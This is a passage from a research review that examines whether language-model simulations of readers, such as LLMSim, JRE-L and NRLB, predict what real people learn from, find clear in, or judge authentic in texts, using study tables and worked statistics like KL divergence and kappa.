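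Results for reading tests are less encouraging than those for maths. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions in the Cambridge test separate strong readers from weak ones. They pooled answers from 42 models, each of which answered normally and also played test-takers of low, medium and high proficiency. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human results, and most of that came from differences between the models rather than between the roles.

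### How LLMSim imitates a reader

The most complete attempt to build a less knowledgeable reader is LLMSim, which Soós, Jiang and Wu developed for *KnowledgeGain*. Its purpose is to estimate how much people learn from a science article. The same six questions come before and after reading, and the raw gain is the difference in accuracy:

Raw gain = accuracy after − accuracy before

Someone who gets 20% right before reading and 80% right afterwards gains 60 percentage points. A reader who starts at 70% can't gain more than 30 points, so the researchers also calculate a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the reader achieved:

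Normalised gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

The first reader's normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. Someone who goes from 60% to 90% gains only 30 points but has the same normalised gain, 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

To see how real readers behave, the researchers recruited 30 STEM undergraduates and chose 30 research topics. Each topic had a scientific abstract, a news article from ScienceAlert and a post or thread from X. Each student read ten topics in each format and couldn't look back at the text when answering.

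| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Raw gain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 22% | 80% | 59 points | 168 s |
| Abstract | 21% | 75% | 54 points | 92 s |
| Tweets | 22% | 49% | 27 points | 36 s |

The difference between news and abstracts wasn't statistically significant. The tweets did much worse, but a language model had written the questions from the abstracts, so short posts were bound to leave out many of the answers.

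LLMSim has five main components and runs GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, through the same steps as the students.

The researchers sorted the 30 students into five types by their answers, and LLMSim mixes personas of these types in the same proportions. Eight students were "heavy abstainers", who give up unless the answer is obvious. Fifteen were readers who remember only the gist, eight of them cautious and seven average. Three were confident guessers and four were overconfident misreaders. The personas describe habits of reading and answering instead of age or education. Some of the prompts come close to telling the model to make mistakes. For example, the average reader's prompt includes the sentence "You answer using this noisy memory."

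A simulated reader can be limited to a memory trace of what it read. After reading an article or abstract, the model writes two short versions of what a reader might remember and gives each a probability. The program picks one at random, and the model answers from that version without the original text. It can't look up a detail that a person would have forgotten, although it can still draw on its training.

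**Abstention.** Every question has an "I do not know" option. LLMSim counts that answer as incorrect when calculating gain but tallies it separately, because not knowing the dose is different from being sure of the wrong one. Before the reading stage, the model also judges whether the persona would be familiar with the question. If not, LLMSim abstains automatically.

With **stated probabilities**, the model outputs how likely the reader is to pick each option, for instance 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for "I do not know", and the program draws one answer at random using those probabilities. This addresses the bunching of answers because less likely ones are sometimes drawn.

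Finally, the researchers calibrated LLMSim by adjusting its settings until its proportions of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers were as close as possible to the students'. They did this separately for prior knowledge, news, abstracts and tweets.

### Measuring the mismatch

For calibration, "close" means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i and Qᵢ is the simulator's share, then

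KL divergence = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose 60% of people get a question about the leaflet right, 20% get it wrong and 20% don't know, while the simulator's figures are 95%, 4% and 1%. Then

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.04) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.01) = −0.28 + 0.32 + 0.60 ≈ 0.65 nats

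The largest term comes from "I don't know", which the simulator almost never chose. If it had never chosen that answer at all, the divergence would be infinite, so in practice researchers replace zero with a tiny number. LLMSim's results were much better than in this invented case:

| LLMSim answers from | KL divergence | Error in share correct | Error in share of "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
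| Prior knowledge | 0.090 | 15 points | 19 points |
| News article | 0.021 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Abstract | 0.007 | 6 points | 1 point |
| Tweets | 0.119 | 7 points | 22 points |

LLMSim still knew too much before reading, and it gave up too often on tweets. Knowing too much is the more serious error for a hospital testing a leaflet, because a simulated patient who already knows the advice can't show whether the leaflet teaches it.

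### What each component adds

The researchers also started from a model that simply answered the questions, and added one component at a time:

| Version | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | KL, all answers pooled | KL, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | | |
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.95 | 5.10 |
| + personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.90 | 4.98 |
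| + memory trace | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| + "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.38 | 3.65 |
| + stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.02 | 1.93 |

Personas alone hardly helped, which matches the results for simulated students. The memory trace removed about 13 points of excess accuracy. Adding the "I do not know" option seems to have reduced KL divergence by far the most, but much of that drop is an artefact. If zero is replaced with one in a billion, the published percentages give a divergence of 4.95 for direct answers, of which 4.65 comes from the missing "I do not know" answers.

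With the new option, the simulator abstained more often than people did but was wrong only 8.5% of the time, compared with 40.7% for people. When it stated probabilities, its share of wrong answers rose to 31%. Real readers often believe something false, and a simulator that expresses uncertainty where they would be wrong would make a misleading leaflet seem incomplete rather than misleading.

The order of the steps may matter, since personas might have a larger effect once the model can abstain. The comparison also probably covers only tweets, because people's score in it, 35.2%, is exactly the average of their scores before and after reading tweets, while their score across the whole study was about 45%. The components might contribute differently for a longer text such as a leaflet.

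### Why single questions fit worse

With all four additions in the table, the pooled KL divergence is almost zero, but the divergence on single questions is still 1.93. One reason is that opposite errors cancel out when researchers pool the answers. Suppose 90% of patients correctly answer a question about when to take the tablet and 10% correctly answer one about missed doses, but the simulator reverses these figures. Real and simulated patients both get half of all answers right, so the pooled divergence is 0. The divergence on each question is about 1.76 nats, and the hospital would rewrite the paragraph about when to take the tablet instead of the one about missed doses, which patients misunderstand.

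Small samples also inflate the figure. Only ten students answered each question in each format, so if one of them gave a kind of answer that no simulated reader gave, that student alone would add about 1.8 nats, assuming the same one-in-a-billion floor applies. The average error is easier to interpret. On single questions, the simulator's share of correct answers was off by an average of 33 percentage points, whereas two random groups of ten people from the same population would differ by at most about 18 points on average. Its share of "I do not know" answers was off by 27 points, slightly more than if it had never given that answer.

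The correlation between simulated and real gains was 0.26, so LLMSim gives some indication of which texts teach people more, but a much weaker one than the pooled results suggest.

The procedure partly guarantees a close fit, because the researchers took the personas, their proportions and the settings from the same 30 students whose answers LLMSim then had to match. They report no test on students or topics they had set aside.

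### Articles selected with the simulator

A second study with people comes closer to an independent test, because it used new articles and new readers. The researchers built a collection of 2,747 abstracts with questions and generated news articles. They kept the articles from which the simulated readers learned something, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write similar ones. They compared the trained model with their strongest automatic baseline, in which the same model without this training drafted an article and then revised it as an editor would.

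Participants recruited online read articles on 20 topics, for a total of 640 readings:

| | Baseline | Trained model | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
| Raw gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points | 0.695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |
| Normalised gain predicted by LLMSim | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.040 |

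The trained model's articles were probably a little better for learning. The improvement of 2.6 points after reading is about one more correct answer for every six articles. Raw gain hardly differed, so the evidence depends on normalised gain, which can vary greatly for people who already know a lot. Someone who goes from five correct answers out of six to four has a normalised gain of −1. Normalised gain is also undefined for anyone who starts with a perfect score, so one of the analyses excluded 62 of the 640 readings.

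When people saw two articles side by side, they chose the trained model's 87% of the time. An LLM judge chose it for only 11 of the 20 topics, which is further evidence that LLM judges can miss differences that people notice.

The study doesn't show that selecting articles with LLMSim caused the improvement, because training on another model's articles might have helped without any selection. The researchers compared models trained on selected and unselected articles, but they measured the results with LLMSim itself. Selection raised the average simulated gain on 300 new abstracts from 0.149 to 0.168, but an increase was likely because the same simulator had chosen the training articles.

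LLMSim correctly predicted which system would teach people more, but its predictions for individual topics correlated only weakly with what people learned. It was designed to correct hyper-accuracy, but it erred in the opposite direction, predicting gains less than half as large as the real ones. *KnowledgeGain* therefore recommends LLMSim only for filtering articles and developing models.

### Can students stand in for the public?

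Part of the mismatch may come from differences between the two groups of readers. All five personas describe a college student, and their proportions come from 30 people. The three confident guessers make up 10% of the panel, but with a sample this small, the true share among similar students could easily be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The share could also differ among people who didn't study science or who read less confidently. The online participants knew the answers to about 42% of their questions before reading, twice the students' figure, although the questions weren't the same.

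Patients differ from STEM students in more than knowledge. They may be tired or frightened, and many have taken other medicines that lead them to expect particular instructions. If they misremember a leaflet, they may fall back on those expectations, whereas a student who misremembers an article about volcanoes has none. Changing "college student" to "patient" in the prompts would still leave the rates of guessing and giving up based on students. To recalibrate LLMSim for its leaflets, the hospital would need answers from its own patients before and after reading, and from a second group of patients to check the result.

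## Does feedback from simulated readers make texts clearer to people?

Revising a text with feedback from simulated readers probably makes it clearer to people, but the feedback itself may account for little of the improvement. Human raters found articles from one feedback loop more readable than single drafts by the same model. However, no study has had people judge versions revised with and without the simulated reader, and the two best-documented loops were published without any check that their simulated readers' comments resemble those of real people.

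Feedback is useful if acting on it improves the text, and faithful if it roughly matches what real readers would have said. Suppose a simulated patient complains about three long sentences in a leaflet on blood thinners, while real patients misunderstand the phrase "carry on as normal". Shortening the sentences may help a little, so the complaint is useful, but it isn't faithful, and the dangerous phrase stays in. Useful feedback is enough for a hospital that only wants a better draft, but the hospital needs faithful feedback to decide whether the leaflet is ready to print.

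### How the JRE-L loop works

Jiang and colleagues built JRE-L to turn scientific abstracts into news for general readers. The journalist and the editor are both Qwen-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The reader is a smaller model from the same family, with 1.8 billion. The loop has four steps:

1. The journalist writes an article based on the abstract.
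2. The reader lists the article's technical terms and explains each one.
3. The editor checks these notes for errors and gaps, works out what in the article may have caused them, and writes advice.
4. The journalist revises the article, which goes back to the reader.

Jiang and colleagues turned to notes because direct readability ratings had worked poorly. In one example, the models rated two passages about a malaria test almost the same, although only one left the phrase "low-cost paper-based microfluidic diagnostic tests" unexplained. Notes don't require a rating. If a model with weak comprehension reads an unclear article, its notes should be poor too, and the editor can see where they went wrong. The researchers also tried giving the reader comprehension questions, but these worked less well, perhaps because the results depended on the quality of the questions and a fixed number of questions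 covered only part of the article.

The simulated reader's prompt undermines this idea. It tells the model to take explanations from the article, but to use "common-sense or specialized knowledge" if the article has none. Most people can't do that when they meet an unexplained term. When the model does it, its notes look complete, so the editor can't see that the article is missing an explanation.

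### The malaria article, round by round

The abstract in the published example describes a way of diagnosing malaria in remote villages. A paper-based test detects malaria DNA, software on a phone helps interpret the result, and a blockchain (a shared record that is hard to tamper with) keeps the data secure.

In its notes on the first draft, the reader described the paper test as using "deep learning algorithms to analyze blood samples", which confuses the test with the software. The notes should reveal this kind of mistake, but the editor gave generic advice: simplify technical terms, break down processes, emphasise benefits and add a conclusion.

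The second round of advice was more specific. The editor recommended writing "secure digital ledger" instead of naming Ethereum or Hyperledger Fabric, and finding a simpler term for "Plasmodium falciparum". None of these names appears in the abstract, so one of the models must have introduced them.

In the third round, the editor suggested calling the test an "affordable, easy-to-use test with a paper strip", which is an improvement. It also suggested writing that a phone or cloud server stores the data behind passwords or encryption, which isn't in the abstract. The journalist's instructions allow it to choose among the suggestions, and the published article leaves this one out. The article describes "a tiny paper device that can detect malaria DNA", which is much clearer than the abstract, although the word "microfluidic" is still there.

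Jiang and colleagues take the growing length of the reader's notes in each round as a sign of better understanding. But by the third round, the notes define a smartphone and describe a blood test that looks for signs of malaria such as "anemia or fever". The real test looks for DNA, and fever doesn't show up in a blood sample. The model seems to have relied more on its general knowledge and less on the article. Although the article did become easier, the notes are poor evidence that anyone understood it.

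### What the simulated reader adds

To compare versions of the loop, Jiang and colleagues averaged three readability formulas (Flesch-Kincaid, Coleman–Liau and Dale–Chall) over three collections of papers. Formulas are weak evidence about readers, but the researchers used no other measure to test the parts of the loop. Lower scores mean easier texts:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 14.50 |
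| Single draft by Qwen-1.5-7B | 12.73 |
| Summaries written by people | 12.68 |
| Single draft by GPT-4 | 11.98 |
| Loop without reader or editor | 11.59 |
| Loop without editor | 11.32 |
| Loop without reader | 11.26 |
| Full loop, reader with 7 billion parameters | 10.73 |
| Full loop, reader with 1.8 billion parameters | 10.69 |

Scores improved most in the first round and levelled off after the third, so the researchers use the third revision as the final article.

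The full loop lowered the score of a single draft by 2.04 points, but more than half of that, 1.14 points, came from letting the journalist revise its own article without feedback. Adding the editor lowered the score by a further 0.33 points, and adding the reader's notes by 0.57. The notes therefore seem to help, at least as measured by the formulas.

It is much less clear that the feedback helps because the simulated reader lacks knowledge. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model to simulate a general reader with limited knowledge, but a model almost four times the size gave nearly the same result. The larger model also played the other two roles, including the journalist, so the reader had the same knowledge as the journalist. The researchers suggest that the larger model flags fewer problems because it can handle unclear writing, but that its better instruction following offset this.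 That's possible, but they give no figures for either effect.

A simpler explanation is that the notes work as a checklist. A list of the technical terms in an article shows the editor what needs explaining, whoever wrote it. One test would be to give the editor only the terms, without the reader's explanations. If the scores stayed the same, the reader's understanding would be irrelevant. Another test would be to give the editor notes on a different article. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a similar test, which shuffled a model's feedback among scientific papers to check whether it was specific to each paper.

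Even if the small model's weaknesses did matter, a general reader might not share them, just as the simulated pupils in Acquaye and colleagues' study often made different mistakes from real pupils.

### Four raters and 20 articles

Jiang and colleagues also had their four master's-level raters, two from computer science and two from biomedicine, score articles from 1 to 5. The raters read four versions of 20 articles, ten from each field, so everyone read articles both inside and outside their own field. "Authenticity" here means factual accuracy.

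| Version | Readability, own field | Readability, other field | Authenticity, own field | Authenticity, other field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 2.95 | 2.75 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| Single draft by Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.50 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| Single draft by GPT-4 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| JRE-L | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.70 | 3.55 |

JRE-L's texts did significantly better than single drafts by Qwen-1.5-7B on all four measures. They were slightly more readable and slightly less accurate than those of GPT-4, a much larger model, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

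The low scores for human writers are surprising, especially on accuracy, since the papers' own authors or journal editors wrote many of these summaries. Jiang and colleagues think the summaries were still too technical, which could explain the readability scores. The low accuracy scores may come from how the summaries were checked. The models worked only from abstracts, while the human writers could draw on the whole paper. If the raters also relied on abstracts, a true detail from elsewhere in the paper could have looked like an error.

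The questionnaire also showed the original technical paper above the article. Someone who has just read the paper already knows what the article is meant to explain, and may not notice that it lacks an explanation an ordinary reader would need.

With four raters, the results generalise better to other articles than to other readers. If readers' preferences for JRE-L over a single draft varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the average preference of four people would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points, however many articles they read. JRE-L's lead over the single draft in readability was only 0.30 to 0.45 points, so four other people might have reversed it. They would have been less likely to reverse its lead of 0.90 to 1.00 points over the human-written summaries.

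*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) is more cautious about a panel of the same size, presenting its results as describing only the four people who read its 20 paragraphs. The readers also answered two comprehension questions about each paragraph, but they got every question right, so the questions couldn't detect any difference between versions. Jiang and colleagues' questionnaire had no comprehension questions.

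The raters also never saw articles produced by the loop with the simulated reader removed. Their scores support the claim that the whole loop improves on a single draft, but the evidence that the simulated reader contributes to that improvement comes only from formulas. Nobody compared the simulated reader's notes with notes by people, so the study doesn't test whether the feedback is faithful.

### Simulating three kinds of struggling reader

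*No Reader Left Behind* (NRLB; Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a more recent feedback loop, simulates three readers with more specific difficulties: a fourth-grader who knows about 3,000 words, an adult non-native speaker of English who knows 4,000 to 5,000 word families, and a reader with attention difficulties and limited working memory. The loop is meant to produce summaries that meet the US Plain Writing Act, a 2010 law requiring clear language in government documents.

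One model drafts a summary of a research paper, government report, bill or patent. Each simulated reader then lists unfamiliar terms, confusing sentences and sentences that lack context. Another model ranks the problems by how many readers flagged them, breaks ties with a readability formula, and keeps up to three of each kind. An expert model proposes edits, such as a definition of at most five words, and an editor model applies them. The loop normally runs twice.

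With GPT-4o in every role, the average Flesch-Kincaid grade for biomedical papers fell from 17.7 to 10.9, which is still above the sixth- to eighth-grade level that Jung and colleagues cite from federal guidelines. But some of the simulated readers' prompts mention the same features that Flesch-Kincaid depends on. The fourth-grader's prompt mentions words of three or more syllables, and the prompt for the reader with attention difficulties mentions sentences of more than 15 words. Fixing what these readers flag will therefore tend to lower the grade whether or not a real child would have struggled.

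One example from Jung and colleagues shows how such feedback can miss the real problem. In a draft about government offices, one sentence gave the number of agencies that had cut their office space as both 23 and 16. The simulated child and non-native speaker flagged the sentence as confusing, but the simulated reader with attention difficulties did not. The revision changed the wording but kept both numbers. A person might well have asked which one was right.

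Jung and colleagues argue that the three simulated readers complement each other because they rarely flag the same things. They report an overlap of only 17.6% for unknown terms in biomedical papers, but this understates how alike the readers are. They divided the number of terms that all three readers flagged by the sum of the three readers' totals, so three identical lists would score 33%, not 100%. In the same data, the other two readers both flagged 62% of the terms flagged by the reader with attention difficulties.

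Using all three also made little difference to the Flesch-Kincaid grade, except on patents. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the grades were:

| Documents | Fourth-grader only | All three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Government reports | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Bills | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Patents | 16.2 | 14.7 |

With the same model, a single instruction to simplify the document, with no simulated readers and no revision, produced even lower grades, between 11.9 and 14.9. Jung and colleagues left this method out of their main comparison because they thought it dropped too much information. That is a fair concern, since a hospital could make its leaflet easier to read by deleting the advice about missed doses. The method's summaries shared fewer words with the human-written reference summaries, especially for patents. But replacing technical words with simple ones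 also reduces this overlap, so the measure can't distinguish lost content from plainer language.

### Did the judges belong to the simulated groups?

Jung and colleagues recruited three undergraduates who were non-native speakers with intermediate English, and three schoolchildren with limited English, two in fifth grade and one in sixth. For ethical and clinical reasons, they recruited nobody with an attention deficit. The judges compared summaries from NRLB with summaries from AgentSimp, which also uses several models working together but lacks NRLB's kind of feedback loop.

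The undergraduates judged 80 documents and preferred NRLB 72% of the time (65% to 77% across the four types of document). The children preferred it about 61% of the time (56% to 67%). The paper's abstract gives these results as "55% to 76%".

The children's result is weak evidence. They judged only ten documents, which the researchers had selected for familiar topics, and the published percentages correspond to 18 choices out of 30 for NRLB. Children choosing at random would favour NRLB at least that often about 18% of the time. The children in the study also rated NRLB's summaries of bills as less simple than AgentSimp's. The undergraduates' preference is much too strong to be due to chance, but it comes from three people, and agreement between raters was generally low.

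AgentSimp was also a weak baseline. Its summaries had average Flesch-Kincaid grades of 22 to 50, depending on its settings and the type of document. NRLB's first drafts with Llama 3.1 8B already scored 18 to 21, before any simulated reader had commented. The judges may therefore have preferred NRLB because of how it drafts summaries rather than because of the simulated readers' feedback. Comparing NRLB's first drafts with its final versions would have tested the feedback more directly.

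The human evaluation supports the claim that NRLB's summaries are easier than AgentSimp's for some non-native speakers. It doesn't show whether real schoolchildren or non-native speakers would flag the same words and sentences as the simulated ones. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback isn't based on data from real readers and may include problems the model made up. Unlike NRLB and JRE-L, LLMSim at least has a link to human data, because its developers adjusted it to match students' answers.

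### Comparing simulated responses with people's

To test whether a model's feedback matches human readers' feedback, researchers must give both the same task. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* does this for reviews of scientific papers. The model's comments overlapped significantly with human reviewers' comments and agreed with them on major points, but the model stressed some aspects more than people did. Researchers who were surveyed separately found the model's feedback helpful. Measuring helpfulness separately from agreement is a good approach, but reviewers are experts, so the results may not apply to general readers.

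The differences were larger in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, where people and participants simulated by GPT-4o revised summaries for particular audiences. For children, the model's versions averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. The model also used a less varied vocabulary, and its versions scored as easier to read on the Flesch reading ease formula (76.8 against 63.6, where higher is easier).

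Some of the gap may come from tired participants. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 34 for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged, and one group of those who remained mostly deleted sentences. Still, the gap affected the study's conclusions. In the simulation, two methods of learning a user's preferences beat the baseline after a single summary. With people, only one method improved over the session, the one used by the group that mostly deleted sentences.

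*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) more thoroughly tested a simulation of readers' responses to stories. It concerns suspense and humour instead of clarity, but uses a similar kind of feedback. GPT-5.4 mini, prompted as an "expert literary critic", reads a story in segments and rates it from 0 to 100 after each one. A second model, trained on such ratings of human-written stories, predicts what the next rating should be. A writer model then produces six possible continuations, and the program keeps the one whose rating is closest to the prediction.

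Ten native English speakers rated stories in the same way, segment by segment. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.87 for suspense and 0.83 for humour, but they were less accurate in detail. On 20 of the suspense stories, the model's ratings were more than 20 points away from the human average at 40% of the positions, and they showed correctly whether suspense rose or fell between neighbouring segments only 66% of the time.

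The model did better when its ratings of two texts were far apart. In another test, people read a human-written continuation and chose which of two generated ones matched it better in suspense or humour. When the model's ratings of the pair differed by more than 20 points, its choice agreed with the majority 82.5% of the time for suspense and 72.2% for humour. When they differed by less than 10 points, people's responses were hard to tell apart. A writer could therefore take a large drop in predicted suspense seriously, but should probably ignore a small one.

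It's less clear that steering stories with these ratings changes what people experience. According to the model's ratings, steering brought the generated stories 12% to 35% closer to the human-written ones. However, the same model had helped select the continuations, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Li and colleagues also calculated this distance using people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9. Steering reduced it from 1.44 to 0.95 for humour but increased it from 0.92 to 1.10 for suspense. Neither change was statistically significant, and with eight story openings for each, the test could have detected only a large effect.

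## Do models judge authenticity as readers do?

There is little evidence that language models judge authenticity as ordinary readers do, although they can match doctors at some kinds of fact-checking. Most studies of factual accuracy compare models with experts, and the main study of sincerity had only human judges. There are more direct comparisons for prose quality. In one, models chose model-written product descriptions far more often than people did. In another, being told that an AI wrote a text affected models' choices more than people's.

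### Faithfulness to the facts

Patients who have only the leaflet usually can't check whether it is accurate. They may notice that two sentences contradict each other, or that a claim conflicts with something they know. But if the leaflet says a missed dose can wait twelve hours and the right figure is six, they would need another source to find the error. Patients who call the leaflet accurate are mostly reporting that it sounds plausible.

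A model with wider knowledge can therefore be more accurate than patients but imitate them less well. Suppose the leaflet makes 20 statements, four of which are wrong. Most patients doubt one of the four, along with two true statements that sound odd. The model doubts only the four wrong ones, so it agrees with these patients about 15 of the 20 statements, or 75%.

That sounds high, but both sides accept most of the statements, so they would often agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

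kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model accepts 80% of the statements and patients accept 85%. By chance, both would accept 68% and both would doubt 3%, so chance agreement is 71%. Actual agreement is 75%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.14. The model checks facts perfectly but simulates readers poorly. The hospital needs a fact-checker to find the errors and a simulated reader to predict which ones patients would believe.

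Models can do well at checking facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared the verdicts of a jury of ten models with the majority vote of seven physicians on whether particular facts were present in clinical summaries. The jury's kappa was 0.81, while a single physician's was 0.67. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury was probably at least as good as one physician. The comparison favours the jury, because a vote among ten cancels out individual mistakes. No single model agreed with the physicians as closely as the jury did.

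Checking a summary for a list of facts also doesn't catch false statements that the summary adds. Such additions were the main problem in *Faithful by Design* (2026), which examined model-written summaries of clinical trials for patients and other audiences. An annotator scored 51 pairs of summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The average score was lowest for unsupported claims (1.55), followed by factual accuracy (2.29). Summaries for patients tended to do slightly worse on unsupported claims.

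The researchers also scored 600 summaries per model automatically, by estimating how far each summary follows from its source. But the study had only one annotator, so it has no measure of agreement between people to compare the automatic scores with.

*FactPICO* (2024) found a trade-off between simplicity and factuality in plain-language summaries of medical research. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote simpler summaries than Alpaca, a weaker model, but added more false information. All three models are now old, but part of the problem is likely to persist because explaining a term in plain words often means adding something that the source doesn't contain. Readers who need the explanation probably can't check it themselves.

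*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies which found that LLM judges agreed with people more closely than other automatic measures did, especially when the judges checked a summary claim by claim. Some researchers still considered the agreement too weak for particular tasks.

The raters in such studies are often experts. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiology fellows each rated 500 summaries on statements such as "The simplified version does not contain any inaccurate or misleading information." Experts are the right people to judge safety, but their ratings don't show what a patient would believe. Jiang and colleagues' raters, who scored JRE-L's articles for accuracy, weren't experts in every subject, but they had the original paper in front of them.

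Asking laypeople to check facts is difficult too. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on online workers, after screening them, running pilots and offering a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed the check, although it was designed to be simple and visible. The models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. The paper concludes that online workers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the task may be subjective.

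The same result suggests that a realistic simulated reader should often miss something obvious, since three-quarters of people missed it while being paid to look. But some of the workers were probably rushing, and patients may read about their own medicine more carefully. None of the results above comes from a direct test, which would ask patients how accurate a leaflet seems and ask models playing those patients the same question.

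### How sincere the author seems

Miletić and Falk measured sincerity by asking 20 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to compare pairs of passages from NLP papers. In each pair, one passage was the original, from 2022 or earlier, and the other was a revision by GPT-3.5. The revision prompts came from a survey of colleagues and students about how they use such models, and included "Please polish the following text". Each researcher judged 20 pairs without being told which was which.

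The researchers rated each pair on four qualities, with two statements for each. The scores run from −2 to 2, and a negative score means that they preferred the model's revision:

| | Average score | Effect size (Cohen's d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.44 | −0.38 | < 0.001 |
| Excitement | −0.25 | −0.26 | < 0.001 |
| Authenticity | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.019 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.054 |

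These readers found GPT-3.5's revisions clearer and more exciting. They also rated the revisions higher on authenticity, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Authenticity here means how connected readers felt to the authors and how genuinely interested the authors seemed in the topic.

Even that small lead is uncertain. The published statistics imply that the analysis treated all 400 ratings as independent, although they came from only 20 people. Miletić and Falk report that some raters clearly favoured the human passages on authenticity while others strongly preferred the revisions. If stable differences like these accounted for just 5% of the variation in ratings, the t-statistic for authenticity would fall from 2.32 to about 1.7 and the result would no longer be significant. The results for clarity and excitement would remain significant after the same correction.

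The choice of passages may also have helped the model. Miletić and Falk picked the 200 pairs by hand from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, and removed those with obvious traces of a language model. This was reasonable for a study of style, but real revisions sometimes contain such traces, and readers who notice them may find the author less sincere.

The ratings contrast with what some participants said afterwards. Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the 20, who expressed generally negative attitudes towards writing by language models. Both can be true, since someone can object to colleagues using a model and still prefer the revised passage when they haven't been told where it came from. The other 15 participants may also have had different attitudes.

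Miletić and Falk didn't put their statements to a model, so the study can't show whether a model would judge sincerity as these readers did. They published the ratings, so the comparison would be fairly easy to run. It should cover individual raters as well as the average, because the raters' preferences differed so much. The raters were also experts reading about their own field. A patient reading a letter of apology from a hospital may look for quite different signs of sincerity.

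### Guessing who wrote a text

People often misjudge whether a person or a model wrote a text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote medical abstracts given only their titles and cues about the journal's style. Reviewers misclassified a substantial fraction of the abstracts, and described the generated ones as vaguer and more formulaic. Experience with language models seems to help. Miletić and Falk cite a study of news articles in which people who often used the models to write were better at recognising generated text. Personas that specify only age and schooling omit this experience.

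Models aren't reliable at a related task, recognising their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews recent research and cites two studies that found no consistent ability to do so across ten models. But those studies test whether models guess correctly, not whether they make the same wrong guesses as people. Testing that would require people's guesses about the same texts.

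### Trained writers and general readers disagree

Researchers have studied more closely which texts people prefer when they don't know who wrote them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

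The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model. The writers never judged their own work. For style, readers also saw an original passage by the author and chose the closer imitation. For quality, they chose the better-written passage.

In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate were left out of the training. The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage and how well they agreed with each other:

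| | Trained writers chose the model | General readers chose the model | Trained writers' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

When the models were only prompted, trained writers strongly preferred the human writing for its quality, while general readers moderately preferred the models' writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing on both questions.

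The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios. These ratios can make preferences look larger than they are, because the paper divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the model's passage 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85 for the model and 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35 for the human, and their ratio is about 8. The paper describes the trained writers' preference for human work over prompted models as six- to eight-fold, but they chose the human passage only about two and a half to three times as often as the model's.

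The general readers' low kappas matter more for simulated readers. When general readers judged quality with prompted models, their kappa was 0.08, which means that two readers made the same choice for about 55% of the pairs, compared with about 51% expected by chance. The 57% in the table therefore averages the choices of people who often disagreed about individual passages. A simulated reader that matched a given person 55% of the time would do about as well as another person. One that always chose the model's passage would poorly reflect how divided the group was.

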